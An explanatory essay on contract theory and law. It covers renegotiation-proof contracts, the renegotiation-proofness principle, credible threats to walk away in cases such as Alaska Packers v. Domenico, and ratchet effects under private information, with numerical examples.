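# Renegotiation-proof contracts: how the chance of a second offer changes the first deal

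## What makes a contract renegotiation-proof

Two parties renegotiate a contract when they agree to replace it with a new one after signing. A contract is renegotiation-proof if, at every later stage, neither party would make a new offer that the other would accept. Economists took up the subject in the second half of the 1980s as part of contract theory, which studies agreements between people with different information. They were more interested in the first contract than the second, because people who expect to renegotiate act on that expectation from the day they sign. Some contracts would work well if they could not be changed, but fail when the parties expect to renegotiate.

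Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, illustrate this with a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. Once they have studied, the teacher gains nothing by holding the test and the pupils would be glad to skip it, so cancelling suits everyone. But if the pupils expect her to cancel, they have little reason to study.

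The test is part of the default terms, which apply if the parties reach no new agreement. Either side could insist on it, so nobody breaks a promise if both agree to cancel it. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) includes the same legal rule in its model: if one party proposes new terms and the other refuses, the old contract stays in force. A new offer therefore succeeds only if both sides prefer it to the default terms when it arrives. On Tuesday morning, both sides clearly prefer cancellation.

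### How a good contract becomes wasteful

In contract theory, the principal offers the contract, and the agent accepts it and knows or does something the principal cannot see. A contract has three stages: ex ante is before signing, interim is after some action or news but before the outcome, and ex post is after the relevant facts are settled. The interim stage can be long. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1988) gives the example of a manager whose decision today will shape events for the next five years. During those years, only the manager knows what he chose, and he and his employer can rewrite his pay at any time.

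A contract is efficient at a given stage if no other contract available at that stage would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Both the available contracts and the standard for "better off" change from stage to stage. Ex ante, the parties must consider how the terms will affect behaviour, so a burdensome test can be worth having because it encourages studying. At the interim stage the studying is over, and the same test is only a burden. Ex post efficiency is stricter still. *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design* (Neeman and Pavlov, 2013) defines it as requiring that the parties end up with the choice that creates the largest total gain in the circumstances that actually arose, with none of their money wasted.

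Dewatripont and Maskin trace the conflict between these standards to two causes, one of which is that some decisions cannot be undone. Studying and effort at work are examples. An employer who pays by results to make a worker try hard also exposes him to risk, and that risk serves no purpose once he has made the effort.

The other cause is new information. Dewatripont and Maskin consider a firm that buys insurance against low profitability. The firm dislikes risk, but the insurer does not mind it. After signing, the firm learns how profitable it is. The insurer never sees this, only how many workers the firm employs in each of two periods. If the contract paid out whenever a firm reported low profitability, every firm would report it. The best contract therefore requires a firm that claims the payout to employ fewer workers than would be efficient in both periods. A profitable firm would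 lose more from this than an unprofitable one, enough to deter it from making a false claim.

In an invented example, the payout is worth 10 to a profitable firm, and short staffing costs it 6 in each of two periods. Pretending to be unprofitable would cost 12 and bring in 10, so the firm does not pretend. But once the insurer has watched a firm hire few workers in the first period, it concludes that the firm is unprofitable. Short staffing in the second period then no longer screens out pretenders, and both sides gain by lifting it. A profitable firm can foresee this before it hires anyone. If it expects a new offer that would leave a pretender 3 better off than the old terms, the net cost of pretending falls to 9, which is less than the payout of 10. The firm then pretends, and the insurer loses the honest reports on which the insurance depended.

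### Three degrees of commitment

How much renegotiation limits the parties depends on what they can promise. In the benchmark case, full commitment, they can promise never to change the contract, so the teacher's test takes place even if it has become pointless. Under commitment with renegotiation, neither party can change the contract alone, but they can replace it if both agree. The teacher cannot impose a harder test and her pupils cannot refuse the one she announced, but they can all agree to cancel it. With one-period contracts, no promise about later periods is binding. *Turning the Ratchet* has a typical version of this case.

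In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), one principal deals with several agents over time. A contract for the current period is enforceable once an agent has accepted it, but in the next period the principal may offer different terms from those she promised.

Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, compare all three arrangements in a two-period model of procurement. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, compare a sequence of short-term contracts with a long-term contract that the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. The difference matters because short-term contracts expose the agent to the "ratchet effect". The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2014) on Jean Tirole's award illustrates this with a regulated producer that has low costs. If the producer works hard and earns a large profit, the regulator learns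 that its costs are low and tightens the next contract. The producer foresees this and works less hard from the start.

A long-term contract blocks the ratchet even if the parties can renegotiate it, because any change needs both sides' consent and the producer can refuse harsher terms and keep the old ones. In *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information*, Salanie and Rey (1996) show that renegotiable short-term contracts can be as efficient as a long-term renegotiation-proof contract, even when the agent has private information.

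### The renegotiation-proofness principle

These problems would be very hard to solve if theorists had to follow every possible new offer and every reply to it. They avoid most of that work with the renegotiation-proofness principle: if the parties can achieve an outcome with a contract that they will later renegotiate, they can also achieve it with one that they will leave alone. Neeman and Pavlov credit the principle to Mathias Dewatripont, who worked on labour contracts. Fudenberg and Tirole, who study effort that the principal cannot see, give a short proof. Suppose that the parties sign contract A, and that both expect the principal to replace it with contract B at the interim stage.

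1. Let the principal offer B at the start instead. The agent was already acting on the expectation that B would settle his pay, so he accepts it and behaves as he would have behaved under A.
2. Now suppose that B would not last, because some contract C could displace it. Then the principal prefers C to B, and every type of agent likes C at least as much as B. (An agent's type is whatever he knows about himself and the principal does not, including effort he has already made.)
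3. Go back to the original case, with A in force. Every type of agent was willing to accept B in place of A. Since each likes C at least as much as B, each would have accepted C in place of A as well.
4. The principal could therefore have offered C, and would have done better with it. She offered B. So no such C exists, and B is renegotiation-proof.

B need not be a single set of terms. It can be a menu from which different types of agent pick different terms.

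The word "renegotiation-proof" is a little misleading. Strulovici (2017), in *Contract Negotiation and Screening with Persistent Information*, points out that the property depends on the parties' beliefs as well as the contract. Suppose a contract is efficient for one type of agent, L, but inefficient for another, H, and a new offer would gain the principal 10 if she faces H but cost her 4 if she faces L, who would also accept it. She makes the offer only if she thinks the chance of H is above 4 in 14, or about 29 per cent. The same contract is therefore renegotiation-proof if she puts that chance at 20 per cent but not if she puts it at 40.

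### What the proof rests on

Step 4 works because the principal herself chose B, and Fudenberg and Tirole warn that the argument relies heavily on her making the offers. If the agent had proposed B, the principal could prefer another contract without contradiction. An offer from the better-informed party also reveals some of what that party knows, which is one reason most early models have the uninformed party make the offers. Dewatripont and Maskin report that, according to work by Maskin and Tirole, the best renegotiation-proof contract also survives when the informed party makes the offers, provided there are two periods and a single chance to renegotiate. The result no longer holds with three or more periods.

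Offering B at the start also requires the parties to be able to write it down then. As Hart and Moore (1988) stress in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, they often cannot, because they cannot describe future circumstances in enough detail for a court to verify later which of them occurred.

Bargaining must also be free, or its costs must be ones the original contract can reproduce. In *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation*, Brennan and Watson (2013) consider a contract to trade 50 units at $20 each, worth 240 to one party and 350 to the other. Trading 62 units at $19 would be worth 300 and 410. If each side must pay an attorney 30 to make the change, they end up with 270 and 380. They could get the same payoffs without renegotiating if their original contract required them to trade 62 units at $19 and give 30 each to charity.

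Whether the charity clause would last depends on how attorneys charge. If they charge a flat 60 for any change, the clause stays, since dropping it would save 60 and cost 60. If they take half of whatever a change is worth, the parties drop the clause, pay 30 in fees and split the other 30, which leaves them with 285 and 395. Brennan and Watson prove more generally that the principle holds when renegotiation is free or carries only a fixed cost, and fails when the cost rises in proportion to the gain. The failure matters only to parties who want a wasteful result in some circumstances, but they may well want one, since the prospect of waste can make someone invest beforehand.

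Another, less visible assumption is that whoever designs the contract can predict how the later bargaining will go. Neeman and Pavlov drop this assumption, and their small example shows how much that changes. A seller owns a good worth 1 to her. The buyer values it at either 0 or 2, and both know which. Under the contract, the buyer states his value. If he states 2, he gets the good at a price of, say, 1.80. If he states 0, there is no trade and no payment. If he answers honestly, the good always goes to whoever values it more, so the outcome is ex post efficient.

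But a buyer who values the good at 2 can claim to value it at 0, leave the seller holding it, and then offer her 1.20. She gains 0.20 by agreeing, and he makes 0.80 instead of the 0.20 he would have made by being honest. He would gain nothing by lying if the seller were sure to hold out for the full 2, but the designer does not know whether she will. The only safe price is exactly 1. Neeman and Pavlov find that in many richer settings with two parties, no contract is safe against every way the bargaining might go.

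### Why renegotiation can only hurt ex ante

Where the conditions hold, the freedom to renegotiate cannot improve the first deal and may worsen it, because it leaves the parties fewer contracts to choose from. Under full commitment, they can choose any contract that accounts for the hidden information. Once they are free to renegotiate, the principle limits them to those contracts that nobody will later want to change. Dewatripont and Maskin make the same point by arguing that if a later change improved matters ex ante, the parties could have written its result into the original contract.

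Fudenberg and Tirole cite a result of Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom in which the restriction causes no loss, provided that the parties know each other's preferences over contracts whenever they might renegotiate and that the agent can save and borrow freely. In other cases, the parties can benefit from an obstacle to renegotiation. For example, the insured firm could have its full-commitment contract if it could not alter its workforce between two otherwise identical periods. Brennan and Watson show that this benefit holds widely, with higher renegotiation costs expanding the range of results the parties can secure, even where the principle itself fails. Delay can have the same effect. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, find that the parties can carry out many more contracts when renegotiation takes time.

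### The points in dispute

This all assumes that a party whose offer is refused goes back to the default terms, but in practice people also threaten to leave. The strength of that threat depends on the party's walk-away payoff, which is what it ends up with if it abandons the deal, after any damages it owes or receives. If a supplier would lose more by leaving than by carrying on, the buyer may be right to ignore the threat, and then the chance of a second offer has no effect.

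Who makes the new offer largely decides who keeps the gain from it. This matters little when the only question is whether to cancel a test, but it becomes central when one party has already sunk money into the relationship and the other can use the new offer to capture part of the return, known as hold-up.

An employer's uncertainty about whether her worker has made the effort can keep the original contract in place. If she is certain that he has, she will offer him a safe wage in place of his risky one, and a worker who expects that offer will not make the effort. If she is unsure, she has reason not to make the offer.

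The oldest dispute is over whether the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they put a ban on renegotiation in the contract, they can renegotiate the ban too. In a 1919 New York case that Attar and colleagues quote, Justice Cardozo wrote: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." Courts still generally refuse to enforce such bans. Attar and colleagues argue that the parties can recover the full-commitment result without the courts, by designing a contract that makes every new offer too expensive for the principal.

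## When a threat to walk away and offer new terms is credible

In March 1900 a group of fishermen in San Francisco signed on with the Alaska Packers' Association for the salmon season. They agreed to sail to Pyramid Harbor, a remote spot in Alaska, fish for the company's cannery there, and sail home. The company promised each man $50 for the season plus two cents for every red salmon he helped to catch. Some of the men later signed papers that raised the $50 to $60. On 19 May, as the season opened, the men stopped work together. They demanded $100 in place of the $50 or $60 and said they would go back to San Francisco if they didn't get it.

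The company had about $150,000 invested in the cannery and could not find other fishermen in time. After three days its superintendent gave in and had his clerk copy out the old contracts with the new figure. The men fished the season, but when they returned to San Francisco, the company refused to pay more than the original sums, and the men sued.

The men won at first. In *Domenico v. Alaska Packers' Ass'n* (1901), Judge De Haven of the Northern District of California held that the parties to a contract may change it "for any reason which seems adequate to them". The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (1902). It held that the company had received nothing for its new promise, because the men had only agreed to do work they already owed. Neither court based its ruling on whether the men would really have left.

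### The test of credibility

A threat to leave is credible if the person making it would do better by leaving than by performing the contract. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, apply this test to a seller whose costs have risen. His threat is credible if he would lose more by delivering than he would pay for breaking the contract. Otherwise he is bluffing, and a buyer who knows his position can safely refuse the new terms.

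The harm he could do to the buyer does not enter into this comparison. The Alaska company stood to lose a season's catch, but that loss would not have earned the fishermen anything. Under the original terms, a man who helped catch 5,000 salmon would have earned at least $150. If he left in May, he gave that up, and he was far from any other job. The Ninth Circuit judges thought it quite probable that the men could not have paid damages, so the lost wages were the main thing keeping them there.

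The threat does not look credible on these figures. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar report that this is the usual reading of the case, though they have argued elsewhere that the threat was credible. The superintendent testified that he told the men he had no authority to change their terms. If they believed him, they worked the whole season for a promise they had reason to doubt, which suggests they would have stayed for the old pay.

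Whether the men's threat to leave was credible depends largely on their nets. They said the company had given them rotten ones. If so, they would have caught few fish and earned little, and would have had less reason to stay. De Haven did not believe them, because he thought it self-evident that the company wanted as large a catch as possible. Threedy's *A Fish Story* (2001) questions that assumption, since there could have been more fish than the cannery needed, or the company may have been saving money on poor equipment.

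### A worked example

Suppose a supplier has agreed to make a delivery for 70. The delivery will cost him 50 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If he fails to deliver, he must pay her damages of 10. If he has no other customer, he makes 20 by delivering and loses 10 by walking away, so the buyer can refuse a demand for a higher price and he will still deliver at 70.

Now a rival customer appears, whose order would bring the supplier a profit of 40. He can fill only one order. If he leaves, he earns 40, pays 10 in damages and keeps 30, which is more than the 20 he would make by delivering, so his threat to leave is now credible. To keep him, the buyer must pay at least 80, which covers his costs of 50 and leaves him the same 30. She will pay at most 90, which leaves her a gain of 10, the same amount she would collect in damages if he left. If they split the difference, the new price is 85.

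The buyer may be able to do better than an equal split. If she learns of the rival first, she can offer 80, or slightly more, before the supplier asks for anything. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, who credit the idea to the law professor Ian Ayres, point out that the supplier would then rather deliver at the new price than leave, so he can no longer credibly hold out for more. This works only if he can rely on a court to enforce her offer.

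### The effect on the first price

Both parties can foresee this renegotiation when they sign. Suppose the rival appears with probability 0.2 and competition among suppliers holds the expected price at 70. If the rival appears, the price becomes 85 whatever the original contract said, because the supplier's minimum and the buyer's maximum depend only on what each would get by leaving. The opening price p must therefore satisfy 0.8p + 0.2 × 85 = 70, so p is 66.25. The supplier accepts 3.75 less than the expected price at the start in return for a 20% chance of receiving 18.75 more later.

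On average, both parties do as well as they would under a firm price of 70. The supplier still expects a profit of 20, the buyer still expects a gain of 30, and she always gets her delivery. Renegotiation only moves money from the case in which no rival appears to the case in which one does.

Renegotiation would not be so harmless if the parties disliked risk. The buyer gains 33.75 if no rival appears but only 15 if one does, whereas a firm price would give her 30 either way. The example also assumes that she can see whether the rival exists. If only the supplier knew, the buyer might refuse a genuine demand and lose a delivery that she values more than the rival does. Hold-up does not arise in the example because nobody has invested before the rival appears.

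### How the size of damages changes the result

Higher damages weaken the supplier's threat. The table keeps everything else in the example the same, including the equal split.

| Damages | What the supplier gets by leaving | Price if the rival appears | Opening price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 95 | 63.75 |
| 10 | 30 | 85 | 66.25 |
| 15 | 25 | 80 | 67.50 |
| 30 | 10 | same as opening price | 70.00 |

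If the opening price is 70, the supplier's threat to leave stops being credible once damages reach 20, because he then gains nothing by leaving and the price stays at 70. If damages are just below 20, he would rather leave, and an equal split raises the price to a little over 75. A small increase in damages can therefore save the buyer about 5.

Damages of 30 would fully compensate the buyer, since she gains 30 from a delivery at 70. Lawyers call this measure expectation damages. A supplier who must pay them can credibly threaten to leave only if the rival's order is worth more to him than the buyer's order is worth to him and the buyer together. If the rival's order would bring him 60, he would leave, pay the buyer 30 and keep 30, which is 10 more than he would gain by delivering. The buyer would be no worse off.

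Damages often fall short of full compensation. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar give several reasons. A lawsuit can take years, the cost of litigation pushes buyers to settle for less, and courts refuse to count speculative or unforeseeable losses. The seller may also have too little money. In one of their examples, a buyer has lost 1,000 and the court is equally likely to award her 500 or 1,500. The average award equals her loss, but the seller has only 1,100, so he pays either 500 or 1,100, an average of 800.

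Whether the threat is credible also depends on why damages are low. If the supplier could pay only 10 because he was nearly broke, the rival's order would give him the money to pay more. If he could then pay the full 30, he would gain only 10 by leaving, and his threat would be empty again. For this reason, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar doubt threats to leave for a higher bidder when those threats rest on the seller's inability to pay damages. They take rising production costs more seriously, because these give the seller a reason to leave without giving him any money. The worked example makes most sense if damages are low for some other reason, perhaps because the buyer could not prove most of her losses in court.

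### How courts treat new terms

In the fishermen's case, the Ninth Circuit judges applied the pre-existing duty rule. Under the common law, a promise is generally enforceable only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration, and agreeing to do what one already owes does not count. The judges quoted a Missouri decision about an architect who refused to continue work on a brewery until the owner promised him an extra fee on its refrigeration plant. The Missouri court had held that promise void.

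They rejected *Goebel v. Linn* (1882), a Michigan decision that reached the opposite result. An ice company had agreed to supply a brewery at $1.75 a ton, then refused to deliver any more ice for less than $3. The brewery agreed to the higher price, and the court made it pay. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar defend this result because the brewery's alternative was to sue a company that could not have paid.

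A judge who applies the pre-existing duty rule strictly must strike down a price rise that both parties wanted as well as one that a party extracted by a threat. American courts have since made exceptions. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a modification binds the parties if it is fair and equitable in view of circumstances that they did not anticipate. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), for example, a Rhode Island court upheld extra pay for a contractor whose costs had risen sharply and unexpectedly.

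Sales of goods come under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted in large part. Section 2-209 removes the need for consideration, so a seller can get a binding price rise without offering anything new. But he must ask for it in good faith. One legitimate reason, according to the official comment, is a market shift that would make him perform at a loss.

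Some courts also require the seller to act honestly, a test he can fail even if his costs really have risen. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel* (1983), a federal appeals court accepted that higher costs had made the contract unprofitable for the seller. It still would not enforce the higher price, because the seller had obtained it by refusing to deliver on the old terms.

That refusal rests on the doctrine of duress, which lets a party escape an agreement if the other side made an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. In cases about modifications, judges usually ask whether the party that gave in could have bought the goods elsewhere, or whether damages would have made up for its loss. If neither was possible, they tend to find duress.

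### The case for enforcing modifications made under credible threats

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that judges examine the buyer's situation when they should examine the seller's. They think a court should void a modification only if the seller's threat to walk away was not credible. If the seller really would have left, the court should enforce the new terms, even if the buyer had no choice but to accept them.

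Their argument assumes that the buyer knows the seller's position. She turns down empty threats, so if she agrees to pay more, the seller must have been ready to leave and the old price was no longer available to her. In the worked example, she gains 15 if she pays 85, but only 10 if the seller leaves and she collects damages. If a court would later let her keep the goods and pay only 70, the seller would foresee this and take the rival's order instead of asking for 85. The rule is meant to protect the buyer, but it would leave her with a gain of 10 instead of 15.

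They argue that the duress test does the same damage, because every buyer who gives in would pass it. A buyer with a good alternative would have taken it and refused the seller's demand. A judge who voids modifications because the buyer had no good alternative will therefore void nearly all of them.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's main example is *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990). A foundry had a three-year contract to supply brake parts to a company that assembled them for the big carmakers. Two years in, the foundry was losing money and threatened to close unless the buyer paid 30 per cent more. The buyer agreed, and a month later agreed to a second increase of 30 per cent, but eventually refused to pay more than the original price. The court found duress on the ground that a break in supply would have seriously harmed the buyer. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar criticise this reasoning. The foundry's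 board had decided to shut down before the modification, and the foundry did close once the contract ended. If it had expected the court's decision, it would probably have closed earlier and left the buyer without brakes.

The argument so far implies that courts should enforce every modification. Courts have a larger role if the buyer cannot tell a real threat from a bluff. Suppose the opening price is 70 and the buyer cannot find out whether the supplier in the example has a rival customer. If she pays 80 to anyone who asks, she gains 20 for certain. If she refuses, she gains 30 if the supplier is bluffing but only 10 if the threat is real. She should therefore pay only if she thinks the threat is more likely to be real than a bluff. If the probability of a real threat is 0.2, she refuses. The supplier then leaves one time in five, and when that happens the two of them together lose 10.

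A court prevents this loss if it can check afterwards whether the supplier had a rival offer. The buyer can then agree to every demand and challenge it later. A supplier without a rival offer does not demand more, because he knows he would lose in court, while a supplier with one can ask for more and rely on being paid.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar show that a court does little harm when it mistakenly rejects a genuine threat. If this happens 20 per cent of the time, the seller will ask for an increase 25 per cent larger to make up for the risk, and the buyer will be willing to pay it, since she may get the money back. In the worked example the increase goes from 15 to 18.75, which is still worth 15 on average. Accepting a bluff is a worse mistake, because if judges sometimes do it, more sellers will bluff and buyers may start refusing genuine demands. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar still prefer their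 test to the alternatives, since a court that catches some bluffs does better than one that never looks for them.

Under this test, the Ninth Circuit judges were right to rule against the fishermen if their threat was empty, although the judges gave a different reason. The result in *Angel v. Murray* is less certain because the contractor, whose costs had risen, might have carried on at a loss to keep the city's business. If so, his threat to stop was not credible.

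### Objections

One objection to enforcing the new price is that the buyer may have chosen a fixed price as insurance against rising costs, and enforcement lets the seller pass part of the rise back to her. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reply that low damages for breach have already undermined this insurance. If the seller would owe little for leaving, the buyer loses either way, and her agreement to a higher price shows that she thinks paying it is the smaller loss. This is a good answer when the buyer knows whether the seller would really leave, but a buyer who cannot tell must rely on a court to spot a bluff.

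A seller may be able to make his own threat credible, which is a harder problem. If his costs have risen, but not by enough to make the threat credible, he can push them up further. He can also take on debts that would rank ahead of the buyer's claim for damages, or fail to arrange a second source of materials and then plead a shortage. Competition for the contract can make this more tempting, because a seller who bid low to win has little profit to lose by leaving, and he no longer faces competitors once the buyer depends on him.

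Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that this weakens their case. They suggest that courts refuse to enforce a modification if the seller could have avoided the cost increase, or that the parties agree in the original contract that the buyer will pay whatever the costs turn out to be. The seller then gains nothing by inflating his costs to support a threat, but the buyer bears all the risk of a genuine increase. A clause forbidding modification would also remove the temptation if courts enforced it, but the buyer would lose her delivery whenever the threat was real.

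Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, argue that a promise should be voidable if the other party obtained it through an earlier investment whose only purpose was to transfer wealth. A supplier who spends 3 to make his threat credible so that he can take 15 from the buyer creates nothing, and together they are 3 worse off. If he knows that a court will void the new price, he has no reason to spend the 3.

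Elhauge (2016) makes a similar distinction. He regards a threat as coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the person would not have done what he threatens if he had been unable to make threats. The foundry in *Kelsey-Hayes* was losing money and would have closed anyway, so its threat was not contrived. A supplier who ran up his costs to gain leverage makes a contrived threat even if he is now ready to leave, because he would have kept his costs down and delivered if threats had been impossible.

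Unlike a pure test of credibility, these tests also depend on how the threat arose. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Credible Coercion*, allow for this by accepting that relief can help the threatened party if it deters people from making threats. Because they also ask courts to disregard avoidable cost increases, the tests differ little in practice. A judge would need much the same evidence under any of them: what the seller's costs were, why they rose, and what he would have done if the buyer had refused.

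## The view that renegotiation costs the parties: when one party has private information

In the cases of the fishermen and the foundry, one party demanded new terms and the other gave in. Private information can lead to a second contract without such pressure, because both parties prefer it by the time it is offered. The second contract may still leave them worse off, judged from the day they signed the first.

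Dewatripont (1989), in *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time*, studied this problem in labour contracts between workers and a firm that alone knows how profitable it is. If the two sides can commit fully, the best long-term contract repeats the best one-period contract in every period. If they cannot, they face the same problem as the insurer and the insured firm, because once the firm's first decision reveals how profitable it is, both sides want to remove the inefficiency that gave it a reason to be truthful.

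### A rental over two periods

Hart and Tirole studied the same problem between a buyer and a seller. A small rental example shows how much renegotiation can cost. A seller can rent out a machine for two periods at no cost to herself. The buyer values each period's use at either 30 or 10, with equal chance. Only he knows which, and his value is the same in both periods. Money counts the same in both periods.

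Under full commitment, the seller charges 30 in each period and never lowers the price. A high type pays 60 in all and a low type never rents, so the seller expects to earn 30. If she charged 10 in each period, both types would rent, but she would earn only 20.

Once a buyer has refused to pay 30 in the first period, however, the seller knows that he is a low type. Under the default terms the machine will stand idle in the second period, although he would pay 10 for it, so she offers it at 10 and he accepts. A high type can foresee this offer. He could refuse at first, get the second period for 10 and gain 20, so he will pay no more than 40 for both periods. The seller may as well write a contract at the start that offers both periods for 40 or the second period alone for 10. Neither party will later want to change these terms, and she expects to receive 25.

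The seller can keep her prices higher if she arranges to learn less about the buyer. Suppose she offers both periods for 60 or the second alone for 30. A high type gains nothing from either, so he is willing to choose at random. Suppose he takes each option half the time. A buyer who does not rent in the first period is then a high type with probability one third. If the seller cuts the second price to 10, she gets 10 for certain. If she keeps it at 30, she gets 30 one time in three, or 10 on average, so she has no reason to cut it. This is called partial pooling, because some high types behave like low types, and their presence makes a second offer unattractive to the seller. She earns 22.5 on average, because she gets 60 a quarter of the time and 30 another quarter.

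| Arrangement | Seller's profit | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment, 30 a period | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both periods for 40, or the second for 10 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Partial pooling | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 10 a period for everyone | 20 | 20 | 40 |

With renegotiation, the seller can therefore get at most 25. In this example, only she is worse off than under full commitment, losing 5 while the buyer gains 10. The total rises because a low type now gets the machine for one period.

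That changes if high types are more common. Suppose the chance of a high type is 80 per cent. Full commitment then earns the seller 48. Separating the types completely earns her 34, because so many buyers pay 40 instead of 60. Partial pooling earns her 45, since only one high type in eight now has to hold back to keep the second price at 30. The buyer gains nothing under either full commitment or partial pooling, so the seller's loss of 3 is pure waste, equal to the value of the machine to the high types who go without it in the first period. Partial pooling becomes the seller's best choice once the chance of a high type exceeds five in nine.

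### Why the insured firm loses too

Dewatripont and Maskin's insurance model provides a stronger case against renegotiation. Insurers compete for the firm's business and only break even, so the firm bears any loss. The firm also signs before it learns its own profitability, so at that point there is no lucky type to gain at an unlucky type's expense.

Understaffing deters false claims because it costs a profitable firm posing as unprofitable more than it costs a firm that really is unprofitable. Suppose the wage is 10 and workers produce two thirds more in a profitable firm than in an unprofitable one with the same staff. An unprofitable firm with efficient staffing hires until its last worker adds 10, so it loses almost nothing by doing without that worker. A profitable firm posing as unprofitable would lose a worker who adds 16.7, at a net cost of 6.7. The insurer can therefore require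 slight understaffing and offer a larger payout without attracting false claims. A profitable firm that reports honestly keeps its efficient workforce, since the insurer doesn't need to deter firms from claiming to be profitable.

Dewatripont and Maskin first consider contracts in which each type of firm has one fixed hiring plan. Such a contract can survive renegotiation either because both types hire the same number of workers in the first period, so the insurer learns nothing, or because an unprofitable firm hires efficiently in the second, which leaves no inefficiency for renegotiation to remove. Either way, the parties can use only one of the two periods to tell the types apart.

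Partial pooling lets them keep some of both. All unprofitable firms and a share β of profitable ones hire few workers in the first period, so an insurer who sees a small workforce cannot be sure which type she faces. Suppose that unprofitable firms are so short of staff in the second period that one more worker would add 12. If the insurer lets the firm hire that worker, the firm gains 2 after paying his wage, and she can take this gain by cutting the payout by 2.

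Her difficulty is with the profitable firms that also hired few workers. The same worker would add 20 in one of them. After the wage and the smaller payout, such a firm would gain 8 by continuing to pose as unprofitable, so the insurer must pay it 8 more to stop it. If the types are equally likely, she gains 2 from the unprofitable firms for every 8β that she gives away to the others. She leaves the contract alone as long as β is at least one quarter. Dewatripont and Maskin's general condition is

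p₂β(θ₂ − θ₁)m ≥ p₁(θ₁m − w),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of low and high profitability, θ₁ and θ₂ are the two productivity levels, w is the wage, and θm is what another worker would add in the second period. The left side is the expected cost of the extra payments, and the right side is the expected gain from removing some of the waste.

A more severe shortage needs more pooling to survive renegotiation. If another worker would add 15 in an unprofitable firm and 25 in a profitable one, the insurer could gain 5 and would have to give away 10, so half of the profitable firms would have to pool with the unprofitable ones. Those profitable firms would be understaffed in the first period so that the second-period waste could stay in place. Dewatripont and Maskin show that some pooling is still worthwhile if returns to employment in the second period do not fall too quickly, which in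 their model amounts to the second period being large compared with the first.

Information therefore comes out more slowly than under full commitment, where the first period reveals everything. In *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) even identify cases in which a firm's owner and manager gain by restricting what the owner can monitor.

Another of Dewatripont and Maskin's examples shows the same conflict more simply, in lending. A lender cannot tell good projects from bad ones. A good project pays back its first dollar with a profit after one period. A bad one needs a second dollar and returns, say, $1.50 after two periods, so no lender would knowingly fund it. But once the first dollar is spent, the lender does better by lending a second to get $1.50 back. Entrepreneurs with bad projects expect this and apply for loans. They would not apply if the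 lender could commit to refusing the second dollar.

### The ratchet effect

With one-period contracts, the rental is subject to the ratchet effect because if a buyer pays a price that only a high type would accept, the seller will charge him 30 from then on. With two periods, she can avoid this at no cost by charging everyone 10 in the first period, which teaches her nothing about the buyer's type, and 30 in the second. Her expected revenue is 10 plus 15, the same 25 as before.

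With a third period, the seller can no longer set a first-period price that separates the types. A high type who reveals himself at the start gains nothing in the last two periods, while one who passes for a low type pays 10 in each and gains 40 in total. He will therefore reveal himself only if he gains at least 40 in the first period. Since the machine is worth only 30 to him, the seller would have to pay him 10 to use it. But a low type would also take the 10, use the machine, and leave when the price rose to 30. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei call this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy in *Turning the Ratchet*.

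With a long-term contract that the parties can renegotiate, the low type can't take an early discount and then leave. The seller offers all three periods for 50 or the last two for 20, and earns 35. A seller with one-period contracts has to treat all buyers alike at first. If she charges 10, 10 and then 30, she also earns 35, but only because delay doesn't reduce the value of money in this example. If money instead loses a tenth of its value with each period of delay, the seller's profit over three and ten periods is as follows.

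| Periods | Full commitment | Commitment with renegotiation | One-period contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.7 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 97.7 | 70.1 | 67.3 |

With one-period contracts, she charges 10 until two periods remain. She then charges 12, which is just low enough for a high type to reveal his type, and sets the final price according to what she has learned. She has to wait longer for this information in a longer relationship. Most of her loss compared with full commitment comes from being unable to rule out a second offer. The ratchet adds less than 3 to that loss over ten periods.

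A calculation in *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024) shows why the price stays low for so long. A high type who accepts a revealing price gains at most the difference between the two valuations, here 20, and nothing afterwards. If he refuses, he can expect to gain about 20 in almost every later period. Over a long horizon, he does better to refuse whenever he values next period's money at more than half of today's. The seller therefore charges everyone the low price until near the end.

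### Hiding a low cost from a regulator

The ratchet effect is more severe when there are many types. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) consider a regulator who pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. She sees the project's cost but cannot tell whether a low cost comes from the firm's efficiency or its manager's effort. If she could commit fully, she would offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what she learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole doubt that she can promise this, because one administration cannot bind the next.

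They prove that if the firm's efficiency can take any value within a range, no first-period payment scheme makes every firm reveal how efficient it is. A firm that pretends to be slightly less efficient than it is loses almost nothing in the first period and gains easier terms in the second.

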